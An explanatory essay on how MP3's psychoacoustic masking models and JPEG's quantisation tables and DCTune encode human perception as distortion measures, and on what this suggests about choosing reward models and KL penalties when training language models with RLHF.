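# Perceptual distortion measures in MP3 and JPEG as a model for choosing a training objective

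## Lossy compression, distortion measures and training objectives

Lossy compression reduces the space a recording or picture takes up by permanently discarding some of its information. MP3 does this to sound and JPEG to photographs. Each relies on a codec, which consists of an encoder that turns the original signal into a string of bits and a decoder that turns the bits back into a signal resembling the original, called the reconstruction. The rate is the number of bits the codec uses per second of sound or per pixel of image. A distortion measure is a function that assigns a number to how bad it is to receive one signal when the sender had another.

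Engineers designed MP3 and JPEG around what people can hear and see, so that compression errors fall where few people notice them. Choosing a training objective for an AI system is a related problem. Training adjusts the system to minimize or maximize this objective, which is a number, and anything the number leaves out does not influence the result. If the system is meant to suit people, the number has to represent human judgement. Audio and image engineers have been choosing such numbers for decades and checking the results with listeners and viewers.

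### Why a codec needs a rule about errors

Henry Conklin estimates in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay from Princeton's AI laboratory, that a phone photograph of about 3 megabytes would take up about 25 megabytes as a raw list of pixel values. JPEG does not preserve the original exactly, unlike lossless formats such as zip and PNG, which save space by exploiting redundancy and return the original byte for byte.

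The loss in lossy compression comes from quantisation, which is rounding to a coarser scale. If the encoder rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 4, a value of 7.3 becomes 8. Fewer distinct values remain, so each takes fewer bits, but the decoder cannot recover the 7.3 from the 8. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes the usual method, transform coding. The encoder rewrites the signal as roughly uncorrelated components, rounds each one separately, and then gives the most common rounded values the shortest codes.

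The designer of a codec therefore has to decide how coarsely to round each component, which requires a way to measure error. Suppose two codecs each reproduce 100 samples. The first is off by 1 at every sample, and the second is off by 10 at one sample and exact at the rest. They tie on mean squared error, which is 1 for both. The second is ten times better on mean absolute error (0.1 against 1) and a hundred times better on the number of wrong samples (1 against 100). The signal doesn't determine which measure to use, and a listener who hears a faint hiss from the first codec and a click from the second may judge them differently from all three measures.

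Conklin calls compression "opinionated about the receiver". A JPEG drops fine colour variation because human eyes are poor at seeing it, and an MP3 drops quiet sounds that louder ones mask. This choice of what to drop can be wrong for some material. Conklin notes that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only sound in the recording.

### Shannon's definition of rate

The mathematics of lossy compression dates from Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon observed that a continuous signal such as a sound wave can take infinitely many values, so an exact description would need infinitely many bits. In practice people only want a copy "to within a certain tolerance", and he worked out how many bits per second that takes.

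Lossy compression needs a distortion measure, which Shannon wrote as ρ(x, y): how undesirable it is to receive y when the message was x. It resembles a distance but need not be symmetric, since mistaking x for y may be worse than mistaking y for x. The quality of a system is measured by the average of ρ over the pairs of message and output it produces. Shannon derived this form from assumptions about the source and the evaluation.

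The other ingredient is mutual information, the average number of bits that one signal reveals about another. If a message is one of eight equally likely possibilities and the output always identifies it, the mutual information is three bits. If the output only narrows the eight down to two, it is two bits, and if the output has nothing to do with the message, it is zero. Shannon defined the rate of a source at a given fidelity as the least mutual information that any system can get away with while meeting the limit on distortion:

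R = minimum of I(x; y), over all systems whose average ρ(x, y) equals v

The source and the tolerance v stay fixed while the system varies. Shannon proved that a channel can deliver the source at a fidelity arbitrarily close to v if and only if its capacity is at least R. For white noise (a random signal with equal power at every frequency in its band), with squared error as the distortion measure, the rate is W log(Q/N), where W is the bandwidth, Q the signal's power and N the permitted error. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a permitted error of one sixteenth of the signal's power, the rate is 4,000 bits per second. Halving the permitted error raises the rate to 5,000 bits per second.

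That formula holds only for squared error. Under a different distortion measure ρ, the same sound has a different rate and a different codec is best. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the choice of measure as reflecting an "application-specific notion of reconstruction quality", meaning that it comes from outside the theory.

Shannon gave five examples of criteria and did not recommend one:

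- the mean squared difference between the two signals, already in very common use
- the same with some frequencies weighted more heavily than others, which amounts to passing the error through a filter before measuring its power
- the mean absolute difference
- whatever evaluation the human ear and brain apply to speech or music
- for discrete messages, the fraction of symbols that come out wrong

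Four of these measures are formulas. Shannon also wrote that the structure of the ear and brain determines an evaluation, "or rather a number of evaluations". For speech, ρ could be the proportion of words that a listener misinterprets. Shannon had no explicit formula for such measures but wrote that ρ "could, in principle, be determined by sufficient experimentation". Some of its properties were already known. The ear is fairly insensitive to phase (the relative timing of a sound's component waves), and its sensitivity to amplitude and frequency is roughly logarithmic.

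A telephone line that keeps every word intelligible can make a violin sound dreadful, so even for a single listener, the right distortion measure depends on the purpose of the listening. Shannon set meaning aside on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication": "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The intelligibility criterion brings a little of it back, since it counts the words that a person gets wrong, but it weights them all equally, so losing a "not" counts as much as losing a "the".

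### From distortion measures to reward models

In a learned codec, neural networks do the work of the hand-made transforms, and training adjusts them to minimise

R + λD

where R is the expected number of bits, D the average distortion and λ the exchange rate between them. According to Ozyilkan, Sriramu and colleagues (2026), in *SoftBinary Coding*, D is typically the mean squared error, though perceptual metrics, which aim to agree with human judgements, are gaining ground. Here the distortion measure is part of the training objective in the plainest sense, with no analogy involved.

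Squared error is a proxy, a quantity that designers can compute and optimise in place of what they care about, which here is how the picture looks. Training a language model also requires a proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert (2025), starts from the difficulty that nobody can write down a clearly defined loss function (a formula for training to minimise) for what people want from an answer. However, people can say which of two answers to the same question is better, a forced-choice judgement that they find far easier than writing a good answer themselves.

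Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into an objective. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a completion (the text the language model produces) and returns a single score. In the last step, the language model produces completions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring completions more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT largely reused, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

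Lambert points out that a preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. By 2026, RLHF is also only one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check of the answer to reward a model. The comparison with perceptual codecs is relevant mainly to the part of training where no such check exists.

The last step of RLHF usually has a brake on it. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

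reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that it takes to encode the new model's outputs with a code made for the old model's. It is zero when the two behave identically. Lambert describes much RLHF research as a study of how to spend a "KL budget", and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the fact that a penalty and a hard limit are equivalent ways to write the problem. (The "distortion" in that title is a different quantity, a worst-case measure of how far a training method falls short of the best achievable result.)

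### The correspondence, item by item

Conklin directly links codecs to language models, with the training objective defining what counts as distortion. Information is worth keeping during initial training if it helps to predict the next word, and after training on preferences if it bears on what people prefer. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the essay, draws the same parallel with MP3 and JPEG, but its "original" is the training data and its compressed version is the model's internal representation of that data. In RLHF as developers run it, the model takes a prompt and produces a completion, and Conklin does not match these to the parts of a codec.

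| Codec | RLHF | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Prompt | Poor: a prompt is a request, and nobody wants it back |
| Reconstruction | Completion | Good: each is what a person receives |
| Distortion measure (lower is better) | Reward (higher is better) | Good in form: each scores a pair with one number |
| Bit budget | KL budget | Same algebra, different job |
| Listening and viewing tests | Forced-choice judgements | Good |
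| A perfect copy, at zero distortion | No clear counterpart | None |

The rate budget in compression and the KL budget in RLHF have the same algebra. Ozyilkan and colleagues write the rate as an average KL divergence, so a learned codec minimises KL + λD. Flipping the sign of the RLHF objective and dividing by β gives KL + (1/β)(−reward), with negative reward in place of distortion. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, give the general result for agents with limited capacity to process information, which maximise utility while staying within a KL limit of some prior behaviour. If the prior is optimal, the KL term becomes mutual information, and the problem is Shannon's with utility as negative distortion. The solutions also have the same form. Shannon's contains an exponential of the distortion, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation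 with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimum of KL-penalised training reweights the starting model's answers by an exponential of the reward.

In RLHF, the prior is the starting model, which already receives the prompt as input. A language model with zero KL divergence from that prior still answers the question as it did before training, whereas a codec that uses zero bits conveys nothing about the original. The KL budget therefore limits how much the model's behaviour can change, while a bit budget limits how much information about the input can be conveyed.

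The KL budget is also optional, whereas a codec has no purpose without a limit on bits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs that drop the KL penalty altogether. The paper treats the penalty as a hedge that limits the damage a bad proxy can do without improving the proxy.

The sharpest difference between JPEG and RLHF seems to be that RLHF has no original to reproduce. At a high enough quality setting, a JPEG comes close to its original however badly the engineers chose the rounding, so a poor distortion measure does its harm when few bits are available. In RLHF, loosening the limit on KL divergence moves the model further towards whatever the reward model scores highest, whether or not that is good.

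### The blurry JPEG

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a better-known comparison between language models and JPEG in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), but he used it to explain why chatbots invent facts. He imagined someone who is about to lose access to the internet and compresses all its text to fit on a server with one per cent of the space needed. The compressed copy keeps the gist but not the exact wording, and an interface answers questions from it. In Chiang's account, the invented facts are compression artefacts, and they are hard to spot because they are written in fluent prose, without the blur that makes a bad JPEG obvious.

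In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho agreed that both are lossy compression but disputed the implications. Cho argued that a JPEG would be defective if it contained things from no original image, whereas a language model is meant to generalise by giving high probability to sentences absent from its training text. Cho mentioned later stages of training, such as RLHF, only in a dismissive parenthesis.

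Most of what matters for choosing an objective is inside that parenthesis. Chiang and Cho were discussing what a model retains of its training text, and how faithfully. One could train the same model, with the same store of text, to give cautious answers or flattering ones, and Chiang's description would fit both results equally well. Conklin's work bears on both subjects because it treats what a model retains as a consequence of its objective. Across 47 language models, Conklin and colleagues found that the amount of information about human preferences in a model's representations correlated with its performance on benchmarks (r = 0.76). This is evidence that preference information goes along with capability, but it does not show whether the preferences were a good target.

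Two questions remain about any distortion measure meant to approximate human judgment. The first is whether it can encode values, so that it penalizes losing "not" from a doctor's instructions more than losing "the", and a flattering falsehood more than a clumsy truth. The second is what perceptual models miss, since they describe which errors people will fail to hear or see but don't account for what people wanted the signal for.

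## How MP3 measures audible error

MP3 is the common name for Layer III, the most elaborate of three audio compression methods that the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), an international standards committee, completed in 1992. All three rely on auditory masking, in which a strong sound makes weaker sounds near it in pitch or time inaudible. Rounding a signal adds an error called quantisation noise, and an MP3 encoder is designed to put that noise where the music will mask it.

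The encoder uses a psychoacoustic model, named after the study of how people perceive sound, to estimate how much noise the music can hide at each frequency and moment. The MPEG audio standard contains two example models, and only the second has adjustments for MP3. *A Tutorial on MPEG/Audio Compression* (Pan, 1995) explains both.

### From sound to masking threshold

The encoder first splits the sound into frequency bands. A filter bank produces 32 bands of equal width (750 hertz each for sound sampled 48,000 times a second), and a transform then divides each band into 18. The encoder later rounds the resulting 576 values.

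The psychoacoustic model analyses the sound separately, because 32 bands are too coarse for an accurate threshold. It uses a Fourier transform to measure the energy at each frequency over a window of 1,024 samples, or about 21 milliseconds. MP3 frames are longer, at 1,152 samples, so the model does this twice per frame and keeps the stricter result for each band.

Next, the model groups the frequencies roughly as the ear does. The ear blurs together sounds within a critical band, a range of frequencies less than 100 hertz wide at the low end of hearing and more than 4,000 hertz wide at the high end. The second example model sorts the energy into 63 groups, each a third of a critical band wide.

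A masker also hides sounds a little above and below its own frequency, so the model spreads the energy of each group over the neighbouring groups, following a curve taken from experiments. Noise below the masker's frequency is easier to hear than noise above it, according to Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*.

The model then adjusts for the kind of masker, since a hiss hides noise far better than a pure tone does. Brandenburg and colleagues give the usual assumption that noise must be about 30 decibels (dB) weaker than a tone to go unheard (about 1,000 times less power), but only about 6 dB weaker than a noise-like sound (about a quarter of the power). To tell the two kinds of masker apart, the model predicts each frequency component from the previous two windows. A steady tone is easier to predict than a hiss, so the model uses the accuracy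 of the prediction to compute a tonality index, which sets the required difference at a value between 6 and 30 dB.

The last component is the threshold of hearing in quiet, the level below which a sound is inaudible even in silence. It sets a minimum for the masking threshold and matters most at high frequencies, where the ear is insensitive. Because the playback volume is unknown during encoding, Brandenburg and colleagues write, commercial encoders usually replace this threshold with a very low one, close to the noise already present in the digital recording.

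The model calculates a masking threshold for each band, which is the loudest noise that should stay inaudible there. Where a band is wide compared with the ear's critical bands, the model uses the lowest threshold in it, because quantisation noise fills the whole band and people would hear it first where the music masks it least.

### Signal-to-mask and noise-to-mask ratios

The signal-to-mask ratio (SMR) is how far the signal in a band rises above the masking threshold. The noise-to-mask ratio (NMR) is how far the quantisation noise rises above the same threshold. In decibels,

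SMR = signal level − masking threshold

NMR = noise level − masking threshold = SMR − SNR

where SNR is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. If the NMR is zero or less, the noise should be inaudible.

Suppose the sound in one band has a level of 60 dB and is halfway between tone-like and noise-like. Halfway between 30 and 6 is 18, so leaving aside any masking from neighbouring bands, the SMR is 18 dB and the band tolerates noise at 42 dB. Each additional bit per sample halves the rounding step. That halves the size of the error and cuts its power to a quarter, which is a drop of about 6 dB. The band therefore needs about 3 bits per sample:

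| Bits per sample | SNR | Noise level | NMR | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 dB | 48 dB | +6 dB | Audible noise |
| 3 | 18 dB | 42 dB | 0 dB | Noise at the threshold |
| 4 | 24 dB | 36 dB | −6 dB | Inaudible, with a bit wasted |

A pure tone at the same 60 dB would need about 5 bits, and a hiss only 1.

Squared error can't distinguish audible noise from masked noise, since it depends only on the difference between the original and the reconstruction. The noise-to-mask ratio (NMR) also depends on the original itself, because the original masks the noise. The hi-fi journalist Robert Harley described a demonstration with two signals that both had an SNR of 13.6 dB. One was plainly noisy and the other sounded clean. An NMR analysis showed that the noise was above the masking threshold in the first and below it in the second.

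### Spending the bits

Encoders for Layers I and II find the band with the worst NMR, give it more bits, recalculate, and repeat until the bits run out.

MP3 gives short codes to common values, so the encoder has to try a choice of rounding to determine how many bits it takes. Karlheinz Brandenburg's *MP3 and AAC Explained* describes the usual solution, a pair of nested loops. The inner loop, called the rate loop, rounds all the values and counts the bits. If there are too many, it makes the rounding coarser everywhere and tries again. At 128 kilobits per second (kbit/s), the budget averages 3,072 bits for each 24-millisecond frame.

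The outer loop, which controls noise, compares the noise in each band with the masking threshold. Where the noise is too high, it multiplies the values in that band by a larger scale factor before rounding, which makes the rounding finer relative to the signal. Finer rounding takes more bits, so the encoder runs the rate loop again and rounds the other bands more coarsely. Together, the two loops shift noise from bands that mask it poorly to bands that mask it well.

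The rate loop always finishes, if necessary by rounding everything to zero, but the combination may not. If the thresholds call for less noise than the budget permits, the outer loop keeps refining the steps and the inner loop keeps coarsening them, and this can go on forever. Pan lists three conditions for stopping:

- no band has more noise than its threshold allows
- the next round would amplify some band beyond the permitted maximum
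- the next round would have to amplify every band

In the last case, the encoder has no band left to move the noise into. Amplifying every band equally would only make the rounding finer everywhere, and the rate loop would undo that.

An encoder can save a small reserve of bits from easy frames and spend them on harder ones later, but it can't borrow from frames still to come. When the reserve runs out, listeners may hear the result. Often the encoder sets the highest frequencies to zero. Brandenburg warns that a cutoff that changes from frame to frame sounds worse than a constant one and recommends a fixed limit of 16 kilohertz, or lower if necessary. Many young people can hear single sounds above 16 kilohertz, but as of 1999, Brandenburg knew of no experiment showing beyond doubt that anyone could hear when those frequencies were missing from complex music.

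The other remedy is to loosen the model. Brandenburg advises setting the thresholds so that the loops normally converge at the chosen bit rate, even if this allows audible errors. The music still sounds better than with a strict model whose loops stop before converging. Developers have to repeat the tuning for each bit rate, and it can be a large share of the work on an encoder.

At low bit rates, the more accurate model of what people can hear makes the worse objective. A masking threshold separates audible noise from inaudible noise, but when some noise has to be audible, the encoder also needs a way to rank audible errors. Suppose it can either leave two bands 3 dB over their thresholds or leave one band 5 dB over. Counting the bands over threshold favours the second option, while judging by the worst band favours the first. *GPSYCHO*, the documentation of the free MP3 encoder LAME, defines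 the outer loop's goal as the least audible distortion, meaning distortion above the thresholds, but there are several ways to add that up. Listeners' judgements don't settle the choice either, because Brandenburg found that for stereo at 64 kbit/s and below, even trained listeners sometimes disagreed completely about how much high-frequency sound to give up for a cleaner result.

### Pre-echo and "Tom's Diner"

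The thresholds so far describe one short window in one channel, and noise that passes this test can still be audible for two reasons.

Masking also depends on timing. Brandenburg and colleagues estimate that a loud sound strongly masks what follows it for about 10 milliseconds, with some effect for up to 100 or 200 milliseconds. Masking before the sound lasts at most about 5 milliseconds. When the encoder rounds a frequency value, the error spreads across the whole window of audio used to compute that value. If a castanet clicks late in a window, the noise starts well before the click, in near silence, and listeners hear it as a pre-echo. An MP3 encoder can respond by switching to shorter windows or by using saved bits to encode the difficult moment more accurately. Even with short windows, an MP3 error lasts 18.6 milliseconds.

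Masking also depends on how the noise differs between the two ears. Brandenburg and colleagues recall encoding "Tom's Diner", an almost monophonic song by Suzanne Vega. A mono coder gave good quality, but using two such coders for stereo, at twice the bit rate, made the song sound much worse. Each coder had masked its noise correctly for its own channel, but the noise on the left was unrelated to the noise on the right. Listeners heard the voice in the middle and the noise spread around it, and this separation made the noise audible. One solution is to encode the sum and difference of the two channels when that is more efficient than encoding left and right.

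In the stereo failure, the result sounded worse despite using more bits. Each coder met a target that was right for one channel heard alone, but neither target accounted for how the two channels sound together.

### The evidence behind the model

The figures of 30 and 6 dB come from experiments in which people try to detect one sound in the presence of another. An early method by Schroeder and colleagues gave results similar to treating every masker as a tone. In the patent *Perceptual coding of audio signals using entropy coding and/or multiple power spectra*, James Johnston of AT&T Bell Laboratories and a co-inventor noted that real signals are not purely tone-like. They improved on the earlier method by proposing to interpolate between the thresholds for tones and noise, as in the worked example above.

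It is uncertain how well such experiments apply to music. Stereophile's *Lossy Compression*, a magazine report on a 1991 conference, quotes Louis Fielder of Dolby Laboratories, who saw "more limitations than knowledge" in the understanding of masking. Fielder argued that experiments with single tones were too simple to show how people perceive music. He had a commercial reason to say this, because Dolby was promoting a competing codec with a more cautious masking model, but the castanets and "Tom's Diner" partly support his view.

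Johnston (1988), in *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria*, turned the masking threshold into an estimate of how far a sound can be compressed without audible loss. Perceptual entropy is the number of bits per sample needed to describe the spectrum just precisely enough to keep the error at the threshold. In simplified form, a component above the threshold needs

½ log₂(signal power / masking threshold)

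bits per sample, a component below it needs none, and the perceptual entropy is the average over the spectrum. This is Shannon's rate for white noise, W log(Q/N), restated per sample (a bandwidth of W takes 2W samples a second) with the masking threshold as the permitted error N. For an SMR of 18 dB the power ratio is about 63, and the formula gives 2.99 bits, in agreement with the table.

Johnston obtained an average perceptual entropy of 1.4 bits per sample for telephone speech, with a peak of 2.1. *Perceptual Entropy*, a textbook section on the method, reports that about 2.1 bits per sample is enough for a wide variety of CD-quality material. That is about 93 kbit/s per channel, compared with 706 on the CD itself. Perceptual entropy, which the textbook calls a theoretical limit on compression, depends on the masking model. If the model overestimates what the ear misses, the true limit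 is higher. According to Brandenburg, MP3 works best at around 1.33 bits per sample, or 128 kbit/s for stereo. By Johnston's estimate, an MP3 encoder at that rate will often have to leave some noise above the masking threshold.

Johnston also built a coder around a masking threshold. *Transform coding of audio signals using perceptual noise criteria* (1988) reports a formal test on a wide selection of mono recordings, in which listeners could not distinguish the coded versions from the originals. The coder used 4 bits per sample, nearly twice the textbook's figure for CD-quality sound, so the test supports the general approach better than it supports the estimated limit.

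### Listening tests

*Datenreduktionsverfahren für hochwertige Tonsignale* (Theile, Stoll and Brandenburg, 1993) recounts how this research became a standard. Brandenburg's codec was a joint project of the Fraunhofer Society and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. AT&T and two other partners helped develop it into a proposal named ASPEC. MPEG received 14 proposals in 1989 and merged them into four groups. In July 1990, Swedish Radio tested prototypes from all four in Stockholm. ASPEC and a rival, MUSICAM, both reached very high quality at about 100 kbit/s per channel. ASPEC sounded slightly better, especially at lower rates, while MUSICAM was slightly simpler and had less delay. MPEG asked the two groups to develop the standard together, and MP3 combines parts of both. Swedish Radio tested the three resulting layers in April 1991.

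The trials used Swedish Radio's own method, which Grewin (1993) calls triple stimulus, hidden reference. A listener hears the original and then two versions, one coded and one identical to the original, and grades both without knowing which is which. Because the original is among the graded versions, the test shows whether a listener hears a difference or is guessing. Pan reports that at 256 kbit/s for stereo, a sixth of the uncompressed rate, expert listeners could not reliably tell the coded clips from the originals, although the committee had picked clips that were hard to compress.

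A listening panel can still miss a flaw. At an October 1991 convention, the audio engineer Bart Locanthi reported hearing false tones on a tape of coded music from the Swedish tests. None of the listening panels had noticed them, according to Mitchell in *"Low Bit-Rate" Coding*. Harley described the same talk, from memory and notes, in Stereophile's *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992). Harley wrote that 60 listeners had missed the most obvious fault, a steady tone at 1.5 kilohertz, in over 20,000 trials, and that Swedish Radio's staff heard it once Locanthi pointed it out. Both accounts rely on Locanthi's word, and neither identifies the codec, so the fault may have come from a defective prototype and had nothing to do with masking.

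Swedish Radio reportedly explained that Locanthi "knew what to listen for". This fits Brandenburg's observation that many compression artefacts become audible, and even objectionable, only after long training. He expected everyone who used portable players to get that training eventually, so he concluded that developers should tune encoders for expert listeners from the start.

Brandenburg criticizes people who rate codecs by SNR. A perceptual codec moves noise to where the music masks it, which makes the noise less audible but lowers the SNR. PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality), which the International Telecommunication Union recommends, is a better automatic measure. It uses a model of hearing to compare a coded recording with its original and predict the grade that listeners would give. In 1999 Brandenburg considered such measures a useful supplement that could replace some listening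 tests, but not the large, carefully prepared ones. PEAQ draws on the same science as the encoders it grades, so where that science is wrong, both can miss an error that a listener would catch.

### A fixed decoder and a replaceable model

The MPEG standard defines the compressed format and how a decoder turns it back into sound, but leaves the design of the encoder, including its psychoacoustic model, to developers. The decoder doesn't need the masking thresholds, because the file already contains the rounded values and the scale factors needed to restore them. Theile and colleagues point out that a developer could replace the entire psychoacoustic model without changing the standard, and that sound quality could keep improving after decoder chips were in production.

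The same freedom allows bad encoders. Brandenburg notes that an encoder could leave out the perceptual model and still comply with the standard. It would be very fast and would sound good on some material but very bad on a lot of music. The committee's public source code also tended to produce bad sound without further work. It was meant to illustrate the format, and some of the companies involved had no interest in giving away a good encoder.

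Like MP3's psychoacoustic model, the reward model in RLHF shapes how the result is made but isn't used afterwards, when the finished language model answers a question. Developers can improve a psychoacoustic model or a reward model on its own, but that doesn't fix results already produced. An MP3 made with a poor psychoacoustic model keeps its audible noise until someone encodes the original again, and a language model trained on a poor reward model needs more training.

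A better psychoacoustic model is also limited by the format. It can detect that a pre-echo is coming, but it can't shorten MP3's shortest windows. Shortening them required a new format, Advanced Audio Coding (AAC), in which an error in a short window lasts 5.3 milliseconds instead of 18.6. Together with many other small changes, this let AAC match MP3's quality at about 70 per cent of the bit rate, but MP3 decoders could not play AAC files.

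## How JPEG measures visible error

The Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee JPEG is named after, developed the standard in the late 1980s and early 1990s. As with MP3, the designer of an encoder can decide how coarsely to round each component. Many JPEG encoders set the rounding with a table of 64 numbers, usually a scaled copy of an example the committee published.

### From pixels to file

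An encoder usually starts by separating brightness from colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the encoder replaces these with a brightness value,

Y = 0.3 R + 0.6 G + 0.1 B

and two colour values, which are scaled versions of R − Y and B − Y.

People see fine detail in colour less well than in brightness, so the encoder then reduces the colour resolution. This step, called colour subsampling, commonly keeps one value per colour channel for each two-by-two square of pixels. This cuts the numbers needed for four pixels from 12 to 6 before any rounding.

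Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT describes a block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform grey through broad and narrow stripes to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is its coefficient:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(x, y) is the value at position (x, y) minus 128, the sum runs over all 64 positions, and u and v count the half-cycles of the pattern across and down the block. C is 1/√2 when its index is zero and 1 otherwise. The transform loses no information apart from tiny arithmetic errors. It helps because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so most of the signal is in a few coarse patterns.

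The remaining loss comes from the quantisation table, which gives a step size for each of the 64 patterns. The encoder divides each coefficient by its step and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies the result by the step. For example, dividing a coefficient of 45 by a step of 16 gives 2.8, so the encoder stores 3 and the decoder returns 48. With a step of 99, the division gives 0.45, so the encoder stores 0 and the pattern vanishes from the block. The standard's example table for brightness uses a step of 16 for some of the coarser patterns and 99 for the finest checkerboard.

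The last stage is lossless. The encoder reads the rounded values in a zigzag from coarse patterns to fine ones, so that the zeros form long runs. It then gives short codes to common combinations. One block from a photograph had 58 zeros among its 64 rounded values and took 31 bits instead of 512.

### Contrast sensitivity and the example tables

The step sizes rely on contrast sensitivity, which is how faint a pattern people can detect at each spatial frequency. Spatial frequency is the number of cycles of light and dark per degree of visual angle. Sensitivity falls as patterns get finer, and at about 60 cycles per degree people can't see the pattern at all. An encoder can therefore make larger errors in fine patterns than in coarse ones before anyone notices.

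*DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) describes how researchers measure these thresholds. An observer watches a plain grey screen during two short intervals and has to say which one contained a faint DCT pattern. Over 64 trials, a procedure adjusts the pattern's contrast towards the level at which the observer is right 82 per cent of the time. The researchers tested 30 of the 64 patterns at three viewing distances. They had five observers, and nearly all the data at the longest distance came from one of them.

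A rounding error is at most half a step, so *DCTune* (Watson, 1993) gives a simple rule for turning thresholds into a table. If each step is twice the threshold for its pattern, no single error will be visible.

The tables in the JPEG standard came from an earlier experiment. CCITT's *Examples and guidelines* (1992), an annex to the standard, contains one table for brightness and one for colour, both "based on psychovisual thresholding". In the colour table, 51 of the 64 steps are 99. The annex says that halving all the steps usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source, which implies that the tables as printed allow some visible error.

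Ahumada, Watson and Peterson, at NASA and IBM, pointed out in 1993 that the example tables suited one viewing situation and came with no advice on adapting them to others. Their own model predicts the threshold T from the spatial frequency f:

log T = log b + k (log f − log f₀)²

This applies to patterns finer than f₀; coarser patterns all have the threshold b. The values of b, k and f₀ depend on the brightness of the picture. In a worked example with pixels 0.028 degrees wide, the threshold for the finest stripes is about three times that for coarse stripes, and the step rises from 11 to 32. The standard's table has 61 for the same pattern. If the viewer moves twice as far away, every spatial frequency doubles, and the formula gives a threshold for the finest stripes about 15 times that for coarse stripes. The step could then be about 160.

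Viewing distance also affects how many bits a picture needs. *Perceptually lossless image compression* tested a different kind of codec from JPEG. It reports that pictures with no visible loss took 0.4 to 1.2 bits per pixel when viewed from six times the image height, and 0.2 to 0.5 from about twice that distance.

### An implicit distortion measure

A standard JPEG encoder's distortion measure is implicit in its quantization table. The encoder doesn't reconstruct the picture and compare it with the original to score how bad the difference looks.

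One can infer that measure from the step sizes. When the rounding is fine compared with the coefficients, a step of Q produces an average squared error of Q²/12. The example table therefore allows about 38 times as much squared error in the finest checkerboard as in a pattern with a step of 16. An encoder that minimised squared error, with the error in each pattern weighted by 1/Q², would choose steps in the same proportions. This weighted error is the frequency-weighted squared error on Shannon's list. The steps match it only approximately at low bit rates, where most coefficients round to zero.

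People's judgements shaped the standard. In June 1987 the committee used blind comparisons of picture quality to narrow 12 proposed methods to three, and in January 1988 the proposal that used the 8 by 8 DCT did best in a stricter round. The threshold experiments then supplied the example tables. However, an encoder that uses a fixed table does not check whether those judgements hold for the picture it is compressing.

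An MP3 encoder adjusts its rounding to the masking threshold of each frame, but basic JPEG uses one table for an entire channel. A clear sky and a gravel path get the same rounding steps, although the gravel would hide much larger errors. Rosenholtz and Watson, in *Perceptual adaptive JPEG coding*, describe a later extension to the standard that lets an encoder scale the whole table by a separate multiplier for each block.

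The fixed table also models a person judging how a picture looks. Jacobellis, Cummings and Yadwadkar (2024), in *Machine Perceptual Quality*, tested how severe JPEG compression affects image classifiers. At a quality setting of 5, accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 79.9 to 63.9 per cent, but accuracy at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays hardly changed. The same compression setting can therefore make classifiers much less accurate on one task while hardly affecting another. The experiment doesn't show that the tables suit machines worse than humans, because photographs at that setting look poor to people too.

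### Fitting the table to the picture

Watson designed DCTune to give each picture its own quantisation table. He listed four faults in a table that ignores the picture:

- People are less sensitive to errors on a bright background.
- A strong pattern hides errors in similar patterns. This is contrast masking, the visual counterpart of auditory masking.
- Many errors that are invisible singly can add up to something visible.
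- If the file has to be smaller than the thresholds allow, they give no guidance on which errors to permit.

The last fault also affects MP3 at low bit rates. JPEG programs usually handle it by multiplying the whole quantization table by one number. This can produce any file size, but Watson notes that it doesn't guarantee the best quality at that size.

DCTune starts with the threshold t for each pattern and adjusts it for the brightness of the block:

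t′ = t × (block brightness / average brightness)^0.649

A block twice as bright as average has a threshold about 57 per cent higher. The program then allows for contrast masking, using the coefficient c from the original picture:

m = the larger of t′ and |c|^0.7 × t′^0.3

Suppose the coefficient of 45 comes from a block of average brightness and its pattern has a threshold of 8, half the step of 16. The masked threshold m is then about 27. The error was 3, and dividing it by 27 gives 0.11 just-noticeable differences. An error of 1 just-noticeable difference is exactly at the masked threshold.

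For each pattern, DCTune combines the errors from all blocks by raising them to the fourth power, adding them and taking the fourth root. If 16 blocks each have an error of 0.6, the total is 1.2, so the errors are visible together although none would be visible alone. The score for the whole picture is the highest of the 64 totals. DCTune adjusts each pattern's step until its total reaches a chosen score, and changes that score until the file has the right size. The output is an ordinary JPEG file.

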